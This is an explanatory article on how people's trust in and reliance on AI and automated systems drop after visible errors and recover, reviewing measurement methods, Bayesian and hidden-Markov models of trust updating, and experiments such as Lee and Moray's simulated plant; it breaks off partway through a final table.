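# How people lose and regain trust in AI after it makes mistakes

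## What trust and reliance mean and how experiments measure them

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a user's belief that an AI system will serve their goal when the outcome is uncertain. A mistake by the system can weaken that belief, change how the person uses the system afterwards, or go unnoticed. Researchers began studying these effects in the 1980s with operators of automated plants, and have since studied them with users of aircraft, cars, robots and programs that advise people on decisions. The subject now affects far more users because of chatbots built on large language models (systems that generate text by predicting likely next words).

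Too much trust and too little can both do damage. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gives an example of each. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

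### The basic terms

Suppose someone writing a pub quiz asks a chatbot for facts such as the year of a treaty or the length of a river. Her *trust* is an attitude. She expects the answers to be good enough for the quiz, though she can't be certain and will look foolish if they are wrong. Her *reliance* is what she does, such as copying an answer into the quiz or not checking it elsewhere.

When a quiz writer uses an AI's answers, copying a wrong one is *over-reliance* and rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that both terms describe acts. So if she copies a wrong date, she has over-relied on the AI, even if she doubted the date.

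An error is *visible* if the user recognises it at the time or soon hears about it. Suppose a user writing a quiz asks an AI system when a treaty was signed and gets the wrong date. The error is visible if she already knows the date, or if a player correctly objects during the quiz. The player's objection is an example of *outcome feedback*, which is information that arrives after a decision and shows whether the system was right. If she doesn't notice the error and nobody objects, it is *invisible*. The *detection rate* is the share of a system's errors that the user recognises. This rate is hard to keep high with language models because of *hallucination*, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief without knowing that six of its citations, which came from a language model, were to cases that did not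 exist.

### The right amount of reliance and the right cases

*Calibrated reliance* can mean, loosely, that a person relies on a system to a degree that matches its actual accuracy or, strictly, that she relies on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) favour the strict sense, which requires the user to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference.

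The two senses can be far apart. For example, suppose the quiz writer asks 100 questions and the chatbot answers 80 correctly.

| What she rejects | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Followed overall | Most quiz answers that can be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 wrong answers | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100 |
| 20 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| 20 right answers | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60 |
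| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

The last column follows from each question having only one right answer. If she rejects a wrong answer, she may still find the right one, but if she rejects the right answer, any other answer she gives is wrong.

In each of the first three rows, she follows the chatbot 80% of the time, which is how often it is right. By the loose standard, all three are perfectly calibrated. Yet the random chooser over-relies 16 times, under-relies 16 times, and ends with at most 68 correct answers. She would do better to accept everything, so matching the overall rate is a poor goal for someone who cannot tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, as often happens when she has no way to check them. Lee and See similarly note that, with automation in general, it can be sensible to rely on an imperfect system even though some outcomes will be wrong.

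A final answer that matches the AI's advice doesn't always show reliance. If the quiz writer already believed the treaty dated from 1648 and the chatbot's answer is 1648, her final answer matches the advice, but she may not have relied on it at all. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed don't account for this and score only whether the final answer matches correct advice and differs from wrong advice. Another ten use the person's own first answer to measure how often someone who was wrong switches to correct advice, and how often someone who was right keeps their answer despite wrong advice.

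Lee and See apply the word "calibration" to trust as well, meaning the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust and trust below it is distrust. They add two further properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates levels of ability, so a quiz writer who trusts a chatbot that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether her trust attaches to a particular function or moment. She might trust the chatbot on rivers and doubt it on treaties, or trust it less for an hour after a bad answer. (*Confidence calibration* is a different thing, a property of the system: the match between the confidence it states and how often it is right.)

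### How an error feeds back into reliance

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. With the quiz writer in it, the loop runs like this:

1. The system acts. The chatbot gives a year for the treaty.
2. The user perceives a result. She reads the answer and perhaps compares it with her memory or an encyclopedia.
3. Her beliefs about the chatbot change, and her trust changes with them.
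4. Her reliance changes. More trust makes her likelier to copy the next answer unchecked, though a deadline can have the same effect.
5. Her reliance decides what she sees next. If she checks answers she will catch some errors. If she stops checking she will catch few, and if she abandons the chatbot she will see neither its errors nor its successes.

An invisible error breaks the loop at the second step. The chatbot has failed, but she sees an ordinary, helpful answer, so her beliefs move as they would after a success or do not move at all. Any extra trust then leads her to check less, which makes the next error harder to catch. Similarly, Lee and See report that industrial operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, and that their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

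The loop between trust and reliance can also keep trust low, because a person who does not use a system gets little evidence that it works. Lee and See point out that this depends on the kind of automation. An operator who has taken manual control of a pump cannot watch the automatic controller run it, whereas someone who ignores an aid that marks possible targets on a screen still sees the marks. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow large. One operator switches the automation on, watches it succeed and trusts it more, while another with slightly less initial trust works by hand and never sees it succeed. Part of the evidence comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray ran with a simulated plant.

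Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, note that the loop does not specify how long a drop in trust lasts after a failure, or when rebuilding starts. Answering these questions requires measurements, and the choice of measure can change the answers.

### Measures of trust

Nobody can observe trust directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found 30 ways of measuring it, 16 of them self-reports. The most common was a scale that researchers had written for their own study, often a single question.

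A single question about trust is useful because people can answer it repeatedly during an experiment. Ebinger and colleagues put 40 people in a driving simulator and asked them over an intercom, eight times in each drive of about 15 minutes, how much they currently trusted the system, from 1 to 7. They asked 10 and 90 seconds after particular events, so the ratings show how trust changed over time. However, a single question measures trust less precisely and doesn't show why people chose their rating. Each question also interrupts the task a little. Researchers disagree about single-item measures. The review *Trust in automated vehicles* recommends using them only when there is no alternative, and confirming the findings in follow-up studies.

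Longer questionnaires cover more of what people mean by trust. The most cited, a 12-item checklist, includes items on reliability, integrity and whether the system is deceptive. But researchers usually give such questionnaires at the end of a task or a block of trials, so the answers depend on memory and may give too much weight to recent events.

Ebinger and colleagues describe two studies that disagree about whether an early or a late failure reduces trust more. One used a questionnaire after the task and found late failures worse, which its researchers attributed to the late failure still being fresh in participants' minds. The other added up changes in trust reported during the task and found early failures worse. Ebinger and colleagues think that result is also suspect, because the session ended too soon after a late failure to record the full loss and recovery. If they are right, the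 studies disagreed largely because they measured trust at different times.

Some experiments measure trust by having participants bet money instead of asking them for a rating. In the trust game that Kohn and colleagues describe, a participant receives some money and can pass part of it to the machine, knowing that the amount passed may triple. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) compared people's average bets at the same level of stated AI confidence, before and after the system had been confidently wrong. Participants can lose money by betting carelessly, whereas a careless rating has no such penalty. But bets also depend on how willing people are to take risks, so a cautious person may bet little even on a system she trusts.

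### Measures of reliance

The simplest behavioural measure is how often people agree with the AI, but that includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. Many experiments therefore ask for a first answer, show the AI's answer and let people change theirs. The *switch fraction* is the share of cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It doesn't count people who already agreed with the AI, but it counts a switch from right to wrong the same as a switch from wrong to right. Raees and Papangelis stress that neither agreement nor switching shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

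For numerical answers researchers can measure partial movement with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Say the quiz writer thinks the Danube is 2,000 km long. The chatbot's figure is 2,800 km, and she settles on 2,200 km. She has moved 200 km of the 800 km between her first estimate and the chatbot's, so the weight of advice is 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she averaged the two figures, and 1 that she adopted the chatbot's.

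*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio is unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. Had she started at 2,790 km and ended at 2,770, a trivial change, the weight would be −20 ÷ 10 = −2. If her first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and gives no result. The weight exceeds 1 when someone overshoots the advice. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, this happens in about 6% of cases in the literature, and researchers commonly reset those values to 1.

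The average weight people give to advice can hide how each person uses it. Studies typically report a mean weight of about 0.3, which could come from people consistently making small adjustments toward the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) explains that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% also averages 0.3. To examine each person separately, the researchers had 89 people complete many rounds of one visual task, estimating the proportions of blue and orange in a display. The most common strategy was to average one's own estimate with the advice, though other tasks have produced clusters of weights at 0, 0.5 and 1.

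When a machine runs by itself, people have no advice to weigh, so researchers count *manual takeovers* instead. Kohn and colleagues note that operators dislike switching between manual and automatic control, so a takeover probably indicates a fairly strong loss of trust, and a milder loss may not show up in the count. Eye tracking is more sensitive. It records how often and how long a person looks at what the automation is doing, on the assumption that people watch what they do not trust. But a driver may watch the road because of rain rather than distrust, and may look at something without noticing it. Ebinger and colleagues report that several driving studies found a correlation between trust and monitoring, while others found none.

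In one driving simulator experiment, trust and reliance were both lower when the drive was riskier. The experiment compared a sunny drive with one that combined heavy rain, slight swerves by the car and a threat to the participants' pay. Average trust was 5.72 in the sunny drive and 3.77 in the other. Drivers took over from the car an average of 1.32 times in the sunny drive and 3.32 times in the other, and they spent 42% and 27% of the time, respectively, looking at a video tablet.

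These methods work poorly for chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a conversation has no clear moment of decision, and that a user may accept half an answer and reject the rest. The quiz writer also normally has no first answer, which is why she asked. Chat logs help only a little. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they record what users write next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions.

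### Why ratings and behaviour part ways

In Lee and See's model, trust guides how much people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of using the system also affect reliance. A quiz writer with thirty questions left to write late at night may copy dates from a chatbot even though she only half believes them. A historian might trust the same chatbot more but use it less, because she trusts her own memory even more.

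Trust and reliance are related, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust scale followed the AI's recommendations more (a correlation of 0.425), but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much people agreed with the advice. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said in interviews that they distrusted AI because of its hallucinations and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily, partly because it was easier to approach than a human expert.

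Stated trust and reliance can differ widely even when people have seen an AI's errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback on an unhelpful assistant and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but they still followed it on 61% of the final trials. The ratings alone would have understated how much they relied on it.

People's reliance can also change while their trust ratings stay the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Participants used its advice more in the first group and less in the second, but their trust ratings did not change in either. The researchers suspect this may be because participants had to answer before seeing the advice, which may have changed how they judged it against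 their own performance.

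## How much trust one mistake should cost: models of belief updating

Someone who gives up on a chatbot after it gets one date wrong may be overreacting, or the mistake may be good evidence that the chatbot is unreliable. To tell which, researchers need a standard for how much one mistake should lower trust. The usual standard treats trust as an estimate of how often the system is right and revises it with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Trust ratings don't fit this model perfectly, since a user who rates their trust at 80 out of 100 may not expect 80% of the answers to be right.

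### The Beta-Bernoulli benchmark

The calculation starts from two numbers. One is the accuracy the user expects, p. The other is her prior strength, S, which measures how firmly she expects it, in units of imagined past answers. A quiz writer with p = 0.8 and S = 10 is as sure of her chatbot as if she had already seen it give ten answers, eight of them right. After c successes and f failures, her estimate should be

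estimate = (S·p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Statisticians call this Beta-Bernoulli updating. Her belief is a Beta distribution, a curve over all accuracies from 0 to 1, and each answer is a Bernoulli trial, which either succeeds or fails. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) estimated S in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* by asking people what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. The further apart the two replies are, the smaller S is.

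The quiz writer starts at 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. One wrong answer takes her to 8 ÷ 11, or about 0.73. Four right answers then bring her back to 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8. (This assumes that the error is visible to her.)

To find the general rule, let k be the number of successes that undo one failure:

(S·p + k) ÷ (S + 1 + k) = p

Multiplying out gives S·p + k = S·p + p + k·p. The S·p terms cancel, which leaves k·(1 − p) = p, and so

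k = p ÷ (1 − p)

Prior strength has dropped out. It affects how far the estimate falls, but not how many successes it takes to recover.

| Accuracy she expected | Estimate after one failure, S = 10 | Estimate after one failure, S = 100 | Successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 59% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 73% | 79% | 4 |
| 95% | 86% | 94% | 19 |
| 99% | 90% | 98% | 99 |

Someone who expects an AI to be 80% accurate expects four right answers for every wrong one. If she then sees four right and one wrong, that matches her expectation, so her estimate of its accuracy should end where it began.

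It can therefore be rational for trust to fall quickly and recover slowly. If a user thinks a system is 80% accurate, a single failure should move her estimate four times as far as a single success. Recovery should be slowest for the systems that people think most reliable. An even-handed user who thought a system was 90% accurate would need nine successes to regain the trust she lost after one failure.

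### Giving failures extra weight

People may also count a failure for more than a success. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that allows for this. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts trust as α ÷ (α + β). Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. With both weights set to 1 and starting totals of S·p and S·(1 − p), this is the benchmark again. The same algebra as before gives the number of successes that undo one failure:

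k = (w_f ÷ w_s) · p ÷ (1 − p)

Someone who gives failures double weight therefore needs eight successes at 80% and 38 at 95%.

The weights also determine where trust ends up. Guo and Yang show that if a system is right a fraction r of the time, trust in it eventually settles at

r·w_s ÷ (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

With equal weights, trust settles at r, the system's accuracy. With double weight on failures, trust in a system that is right 80% of the time settles at about 0.67, and further experience doesn't correct it. But once a user's trust has settled there, she recovers from a new failure in 2 × 0.67 ÷ 0.33 = 4 successes, the same number as a user who weights successes and failures equally. So for people who have used a system for a long time, recovery time is a poor indicator of whether they overweight failures, and their level of trust is a better one.

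### What the measured weights look like

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every trial. Their 75 participants studied a set of pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, an automated aid recommended one of the two. Participants then gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

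A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and a right one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9, so failures moved trust roughly three times as far as successes. An unbiased user who thought the aid was 75% accurate would show the same ratio, although researchers in this field call such a gap a negativity bias.

The ratings after the last trial are better evidence. They averaged 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, somewhat below the aid's real accuracy in each. If we read these ratings as probabilities and assume trust had settled by then, Guo and Yang's formula implies that failures weighed about 1.4 to 2 times as much as successes. Both assumptions are questionable, particularly the second, since 40 trials may be too few for trust to settle. Still, the ratings suggest that failures weighed somewhat more than successes, but well under three times as much.

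Guo and Yang fitted their model to 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials, looking for threats in the drones' images. For most of them, the failure weight was larger than the success weight. The model's typical error in predicting a person's trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older model by Lee and Moray. Guo and Yang attribute the smaller error partly to how the totals in their model grow. As a result of that growth, an early failure changes trust a lot, but the same failure after 80 trials barely changes it. The older model has no such effect.

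In a larger experiment, Chung and Yang (2024, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*) gave 130 people a threat detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Failures carried more weight than successes on average (2.57 versus 1.64), but this was due to 25 participants whose weights averaged 6.48 for failures and only 0.43 for successes. Without them, successes would have carried slightly more weight than failures.

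The weight people give to errors and correct answers can also depend on the AI. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), an AI stated its confidence in each answer, and participants had to learn how reliable that confidence was. When the AI was overconfident, errors shifted their baseline trust more than correct answers did (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). When it was underconfident, correct answers had the larger effect (0.51 against 0.14). The researchers explain this by proposing that people learn most from whichever outcome best exposes the flaw in the AI's confidence. If so, a heavy weight on failures is sometimes a sensible response to a particular AI and shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of the user.

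### Types of trust trajectory

Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. The trust of *Bayesian decision makers* rises and falls with the system's performance and then steadies. *Disbelievers* report low trust throughout, and the trust of *oscillators* swings widely. Chung and Yang found the same types:

| Type | People | Success weight | Failure weight | Model's typical error | Trials in which they followed the detector without checking |
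|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision maker | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.057 | 42% |
| Disbeliever | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.064 | 18% |
| Oscillator | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.243 | 40% |

The name "Bayesian decision maker" is a little misleading, because the model predicts disbelievers almost as well. Disbelievers update in the same orderly way, but their weights keep trust from building up. With the average weights for each type, trust in a detector that is right 66% of the time would settle near 0.70 for Bayesian decision makers and near 0.11 for disbelievers. The model fails to predict oscillators, so their weights don't mean much.

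Disbelievers finished with 963 points on average, against 1,082 for the Bayesian type. They checked the images themselves in 78% of trials, which left less time for a second task that also earned points, and their threat detection was not significantly better.

These types may not be distinct kinds of people. The sorting procedure uses only a person's average trust and how badly the model fits them, so it would separate low-trust users from the rest even if trust varied smoothly across the population. Predicting someone's type in advance is also hard. Chung and Yang's method, which uses seven personal characteristics, was right 70% of the time. Guessing "Bayesian" for everyone in their sample would have been equally accurate, although it would never have identified a disbeliever.

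Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation before they started, both in this experiment and in an earlier one with 45 people, reported in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022).

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark counts errors regardless of their consequences. In the picture experiment, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led someone to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 points when the person kept their answer, even though both errors were equal evidence about the aid's accuracy.

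Bhat and colleagues accounted for the consequences of advice by changing the definition of success. In their task, a drone advised a soldier whether to send an armoured robot into a building first. Sending the robot took about ten seconds, while meeting a threat without it reduced the soldier's health. The drone succeeded if following its advice led to a better outcome than doing the opposite. But their model weights every failure equally, whether it wasted ten seconds or injured the soldier.

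Stakes matter more directly for reliance. Suppose a wrong quiz answer is four times as bad as the effort of checking one. The quiz writer should then check whenever she puts the chatbot's accuracy below 75%. At 80%, she doesn't check. One error lowers her estimate by only seven points, to 73%, but now she should check every answer. After two correct answers, her estimate is 77% and she can stop checking. She stopped relying on the chatbot after a small drop in trust and resumed before her trust had fully recovered, since her estimate needs two more correct answers to return to 80%.

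The formula also assumes that the system's accuracy never changes, as Guo and Yang acknowledge, but users may reasonably suspect that something has broken. Suppose the quiz writer believes that her chatbot is right 95% of the time when it works and 30% of the time when it is faulty, and that there is a 1% chance it is faulty. She therefore expects about 94% accuracy. An error is 14 times as likely from a faulty chatbot, so one error raises the chance of a fault to 12% and lowers her accuracy estimate to 87%. A second error in a row raises the chance of a fault to 66% and lowers her estimate to 52%. Under the benchmark with S = 10, her estimate after both errors would be 79%.

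So a sudden collapse of trust can be rational too, and in this case trust can recover quickly. A working chatbot is about three times as likely as a faulty one to give a correct answer, and three correct answers more than undo the first error. The rule p ÷ (1 − p) would have required about 17 correct answers. We should therefore expect slow recovery for highly trusted systems only from users who think the system's accuracy is fixed.

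The benchmark gives the same final estimate for any order of successes and failures, but when a system can change, recent results deserve more weight than old ones. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), the order of an agent's good and bad performances affected people's trust, possibly because people gave more weight to recent performances.

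A single estimate also doesn't account for the question's subject. If a wrong treaty date lowers the quiz writer's trust only on treaties, her trust may fall further there than the benchmark implies and not at all on rivers. But people may not separate subjects this way, since Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about an AI carried over from one kind of task to the next. Users can also sort answers by the AI's stated confidence. A confidently wrong answer then gives them reason to doubt all the AI's other confident answers, which may partly explain why trust recovered so slowly in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*.

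### Hidden states and sudden switches

Some researchers use a *hidden Markov model* instead of a smoothly moving estimate. In this model, a person is always in one of a few states, such as high or low trust, that can't be observed directly. After each result, she either stays in that state or jumps to another, with probabilities that depend on her current state and the result. How likely she is to follow the AI depends on her state, and researchers infer the states from people's choices.

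In the benchmark, a hundred past successes reduce how much trust the user loses after the next error. In a simple hidden Markov model, past successes only help put the user in the high-trust state. Once she is there, the hundredth error is as likely to move her out as the first.

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, fitted such a model to 245 people who judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI advised them on 20 profiles and gave correct advice on 15 of them. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct. A model with three states fitted best, and the researchers labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each one accepted the advice.

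People in the high state were 15 percentage points more likely to leave it after accepting a wrong recommendation than after accepting a right one. Accepting a wrong recommendation made people in the medium state 12 points more likely to fall to the low state. People changed states slightly less often when wrong decisions carried a larger penalty.

People in the low state were 19 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting a correct recommendation than after accepting a wrong one, which makes little sense if the states are levels of trust. The model estimates the states only from whether people accepted or rejected advice. Because people also accept advice when they happen to agree with it, the states may partly reflect something other than trust.

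Self-confidence may also affect whether people rely on a system. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) used data from 340 people to fit a model with two hidden quantities, trust and self-confidence, each either high or low. In such a model, a person can stop relying on a system because her self-confidence has risen. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models people supervising a robot. Its model has only two states, high and low trust, but reliance also depends on the difficulty of the task.

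Li and colleagues also tested a rival model in which trust changes gradually. It sometimes predicted how many people would accept the advice on a given task as well as their hidden Markov model did, but it was clearly worse at predicting what each person would do. Part of the hidden Markov model's advantage may come from its greater flexibility. Group averages are bound to be poor at separating the two models. Imagine 100 people who follow an AI's advice 90% of the time in a high-trust state and 30% of the time in a low-trust state. If all start in the high-trust state and one error moves 20 of them to the low one, average reliance falls from 90% to 78%. This looks like a modest loss of trust by everyone, although 80 people have not changed. If each later success gives the other 20 a one-in-ten chance of returning to the high-trust state, the average will climb slowly, even though each person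 recovers in a single step.

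## Whether trust falls gradually or abruptly after a visible error

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in it after every trial. The plant had two pumps and a heater, each of which participants could run by hand or leave on automatic. According to Yang and colleagues, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust ratings rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

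### A sharp fall with a short tail

Lee and Moray fitted a time-series equation to the ratings, which predicts trust on each trial from what happened on that trial and the one before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the equation for fighter pilots and give its original coefficients. Multiplied out, it reads

trust = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance

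Trust runs from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage of the best the plant could do. The fault term is 0 when the pump works, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the pump misses its setting by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%.

The first term creates a lag, because 57% of any change in trust carries over to the next trial. For the largest fault, and leaving aside its effect on the plant's output, the equation implies these losses:

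| Trials since the fault began | Points of trust lost if the fault lasts one trial | Points of trust lost if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Eventually | 0 | 4.1 |

If the fault continues, about 70% of the eventual loss of trust comes on the first trial and the rest over the next few. If the pump recovers at once, most of the trust does too, but a small part of the loss persists. Each ten-point drop in performance lowers trust by about another 0.6 points. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis on a simulated plant of the same kind, also reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

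According to Raeth and Reising, Lee and Moray found that looking back more than one trial didn't improve the fit. An old fault still has a small and shrinking influence, because trust on the previous trial already contains a share of the trust before it.

The equation can't show whether trust has a breaking point, because its form rules one out. A given fault lowers trust by the same number of points whether the operator's trust is at 9 or 4, and a tenth fault lowers it as much as the first. If some operators had put up with the pump for a while and then lost all trust in it, the fitted equation would still describe a smooth response. The ratings may also have followed the plant's performance more closely than trust usually would. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* points out that the instructions asked participants to assess that performance,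 which may have encouraged them to tie their trust ratings to it.

How abrupt a fall in trust looks also depends on how often researchers measure it. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in which trust declined sharply after one or two failures among 20 successes. But participants rated their trust only five times, too few to tell whether the decline took one trial or several. Ebinger and colleagues collected ratings more often in their driving study, which could track a fall more closely.

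### Bets after a run of confident errors

The experiment in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* measured trust with bets. For each of 60 questions, participants saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had to rely on the stated confidence.

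The AI was simulated, and at first its stated confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. It was right 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45% to 85% when right and 20% to 55% when wrong. Someone who accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of answers correctly. The 39 people in the control group, who saw only answers of this kind, judged 89% correctly, so they had learned to use the AI's confidence almost as well as possible.

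Another group of 30 saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones stated with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. Their bets averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and they judged 78% of answers correctly. In a finer breakdown, people who saw five wrong answers were right 86% of the time up to question 40 and 90% after it. The 78% therefore seems to include the five wrong answers, and probably overstates the lasting harm to their judgement.

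The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | People | Estimated change in bets (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
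| 3 | 39 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

Bets fell further with each increase in the number of bad answers up to five, and then stopped falling. One bad answer lowered bets by an estimated half a cent, a larger drop per error than in any other group. That drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but this doesn't show that a single error is harmless, because 27 people may have been too few to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

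The levelling off may come partly from what the bets measure. Participants bet on their own judgement of whether the AI was right, so someone who was sure it was wrong could also bet 10 cents, and a high bet didn't necessarily mean trust in the AI. After nine confidently wrong answers in a row, a participant might expect the next confident answer to be wrong too and bet heavily against it. That would keep bets up while making judgements worse once the AI returned to normal. The group that saw nine bad answers did have the lowest accuracy up to question 40, and it earned only 118 cents from question 19 onwards, compared with 207 in the control group.

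Correct answers stated with low confidence also reduced trust. A group of 40 people saw five correct answers stated with only 10% to 40% confidence in place of the five wrong ones. Their bets ended up lower than the control group's, but fell less than after confident errors. Earnings were only slightly higher than after confident errors, at 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0. The control group made 5.2 cents.

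Distrust also spread from one subject to another. Two more groups of 31 people each answered a mix of mathematics and trivia questions, and the AI was confidently wrong in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, in the other. Losing trust in both subjects may be sensible if people suspect that one faulty system produces both kinds of answer.

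### Belief reports that do not move

Averages like these can hide how individuals react, so Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, re-examined individual reports from their earlier experiment. In that experiment, 240 people each completed ten trials of each of three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning travel and answering questions about images. On each of the 7,200 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then reported, from 0 to 100, how strongly they believed the AI would be right in future.

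People's belief reports did not change after 67.3% of trials. In the sequences that the researchers compared with theoretical models, reports moved by an average of 4 points per trial. Because two thirds of the changes were zero, the remaining third must have averaged about 12 points, so hardly anyone's reports would have moved in steady 4-point steps.

The researchers also compared each change with the corresponding change in the Bayesian benchmark. A slope of 1 would mean that reports changed one-for-one with the benchmark, and a slope of 0 that the two were unrelated. The slope was 0.494 over all trials but 0.949 among reports that moved. Individual reports tended either to stay where they were or to move about as far as the benchmark, so learning from feedback at half the proper speed is a poor description of most of them.

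People were more likely to change their reports after surprising feedback. For someone who expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, the study's statistical model implies that the odds of changing her report would be about 2.2 times as high after a wrong answer as after a right one. If she did change it, her new report would be about 19 points lower after a wrong answer than after a right one.

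People differed a good deal in how often they changed their reports. Each person gave ten reports on each of three tasks, and the researchers analyzed each set of ten separately. "No change" was the best description of all three sets for 42 people and of none for 125. Some people never changed a report in all 30 trials. They still seem to have had something to learn, because their feedback was just as surprising as everyone else's and their final beliefs were further from the AI's real accuracy (off by 29.5 points on average, against 21.1 for the rest).

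Biswas and colleagues warn that people may report the same level of trust even when their belief has changed, because they round their answers, ignore small changes or grow tired of moving the slider. Suppose the quiz writer always rounds her reported trust in her chatbot to the nearest ten. Two errors lower her belief from 80 to 77 and then to 74, but she reports 80, 80 and 70. Her steady loss of trust looks like indifference followed by a sudden drop. The slope of 0.949 excludes every trial on which people showed no reaction, so we can't conclude from it that people update almost perfectly whenever they update at all.

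### How an average can hide sudden falls

Rounding can make a gradual loss look sudden. Averaging can do the reverse. Imagine five people who use the same AI and see it make five errors. Each starts with a trust rating of 80 and drops straight to 30, but they have different amounts of patience:

| Errors seen | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Person E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
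| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
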